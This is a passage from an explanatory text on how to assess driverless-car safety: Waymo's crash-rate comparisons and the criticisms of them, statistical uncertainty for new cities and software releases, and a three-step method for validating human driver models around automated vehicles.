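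Another criticism is that about half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to injure. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles cause injuries. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer for the overall rate, but the exact size of the injury reduction remains uncertain.

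The crash descriptions come from the operators. Jang had a language model classify them and checked the results against separately recorded contact points on the vehicles. The model recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other car. Teoh and colleagues also took the vehicles' roles from these descriptions, so their count of two Waymos hitting the car ahead may be too low, although three people reading carefully may do better than the model.

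Their judgement of which crashes a person would report can also be checked against the federal records, which list police involvement for 16% of the crashes they excluded, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the ones they were sure of. In total, that is about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they kept. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, counting every crash with police involvement would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%. This is probably an upper limit on the error, because police may attend a crash without filing the kind of report that enters the human statistics.

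Jang describes a less favourable result from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated and assisted vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and about twice as high when turning. Because the group includes driver-assisted cars, the result doesn't contradict the figures for driverless cars.

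### What logs of human driving can't measure

A fleet's crash record has an advantage over any method that starts from human logs, because it measures the system with the controller in it. If drivers cut in more closely ahead of a Waymo, or pedestrians step out more often, the record includes the effect on crashes. In the terms used for the crossing, the data come from P_new and the concentrability coefficient is 1. The comparison doesn't require a complete list of states or an estimate of anyone's action probabilities.

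Waymo's comparison gives an average for the conditions in which its fleet has driven. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo is restricted to urban roads that it has already mapped. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

When driverless cars start operating in a new city, there is almost no evidence of how safe they are there. By the end of 2024, driverless Waymos had driven 0.56 million miles in Austin and had two police-reportable crashes, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. An exact 95% interval for the Waymo rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the vehicles could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers. The early figure was too uncertain to justify stopping or to show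 that the record from Phoenix would carry over.

New software raises the same difficulty. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too little data. Its cars have had about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. A release five times as dangerous as average would still have a one-in-three chance of driving 20 million miles without such a crash. The total is close to the 275 million miles that a fleet must drive without a death in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes one unchanged controller. Waymo doesn't yet compare fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low.

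The record provides the least evidence about roads where many vehicles are automated. In 2024, Waymo's driverless cars drove about one mile for every 2,100 that people drove on comparable roads in the same urban areas. The share was higher on the streets the cars served, but most drivers and pedestrians had still met few of them and had little opportunity to learn how one responds when somebody cuts in front of it. If habits change with the share of automated traffic, as they did in the truck simulator, the low crash rate may change too.

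### Validating a driver model for the interactions it will face

To predict how people's driving will change around automated vehicles, an engineer needs a model of how people react to them. Siebinga and colleagues propose checking such a model in three steps.

1. *Select situations.* Extract one kind of situation from recorded traffic, such as all lane changes to the left. Choosing by the type of manoeuvre, rather than by details such as a minimum speed, keeps the natural variety of behaviour.
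2. *Check the manoeuvre.* Start the model where each recorded driver started and see whether it also changes lane, or instead follows the car ahead, crashes or leaves the road.
3. *Check the margins.* For the runs with a plausible manoeuvre, compare the time gap and the time to collision with those of the human drivers.

The second step comes first because a small average error in position does not rule out a collision. A simulated car may stay within a metre or two of the recorded path and still hit the vehicle in the next lane.

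The 40% agreement reported earlier came from the second step, under conditions that favoured the model. Siebinga and colleagues inferred what each driver valued from that driver's own lane change, then tested the model in the same scene and gave it the future paths of all the other vehicles. The model crashed in 26.7% of the 3,279 runs and left the road in another 15.0%. Fitting had already failed for a further 2,302 lane changes. Even when the model changed lane, it left less time to a collision than people did. The researchers set no pass mark, because controllers differ in how much error they can tolerate.

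Their recordings come from ordinary German motorways, so passing the test would show only that the model predicts how people drive around each other. To validate it for an automated vehicle, the engineer has to take the situations in the first step from recordings that include that vehicle. In the cut-in data, for example, a model fitted to human traffic would predict that 51.8% of gaps are under 10 m, but 68.0% of the gaps ahead of the Waymo were. About 100 cut-ins are enough to detect a difference of that size with a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of a false negative.

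More data is needed on the smallest gaps, which matter most for crashes. Only about 64 of the 706 drivers cut in with less than 5 m to spare, and a model could match the median gap but still be badly wrong about how often these close cut-ins happen. The engineer should therefore test close cut-ins separately, and repeat the test whenever a new release changes how the vehicle brakes or yields, because people may respond to that too.
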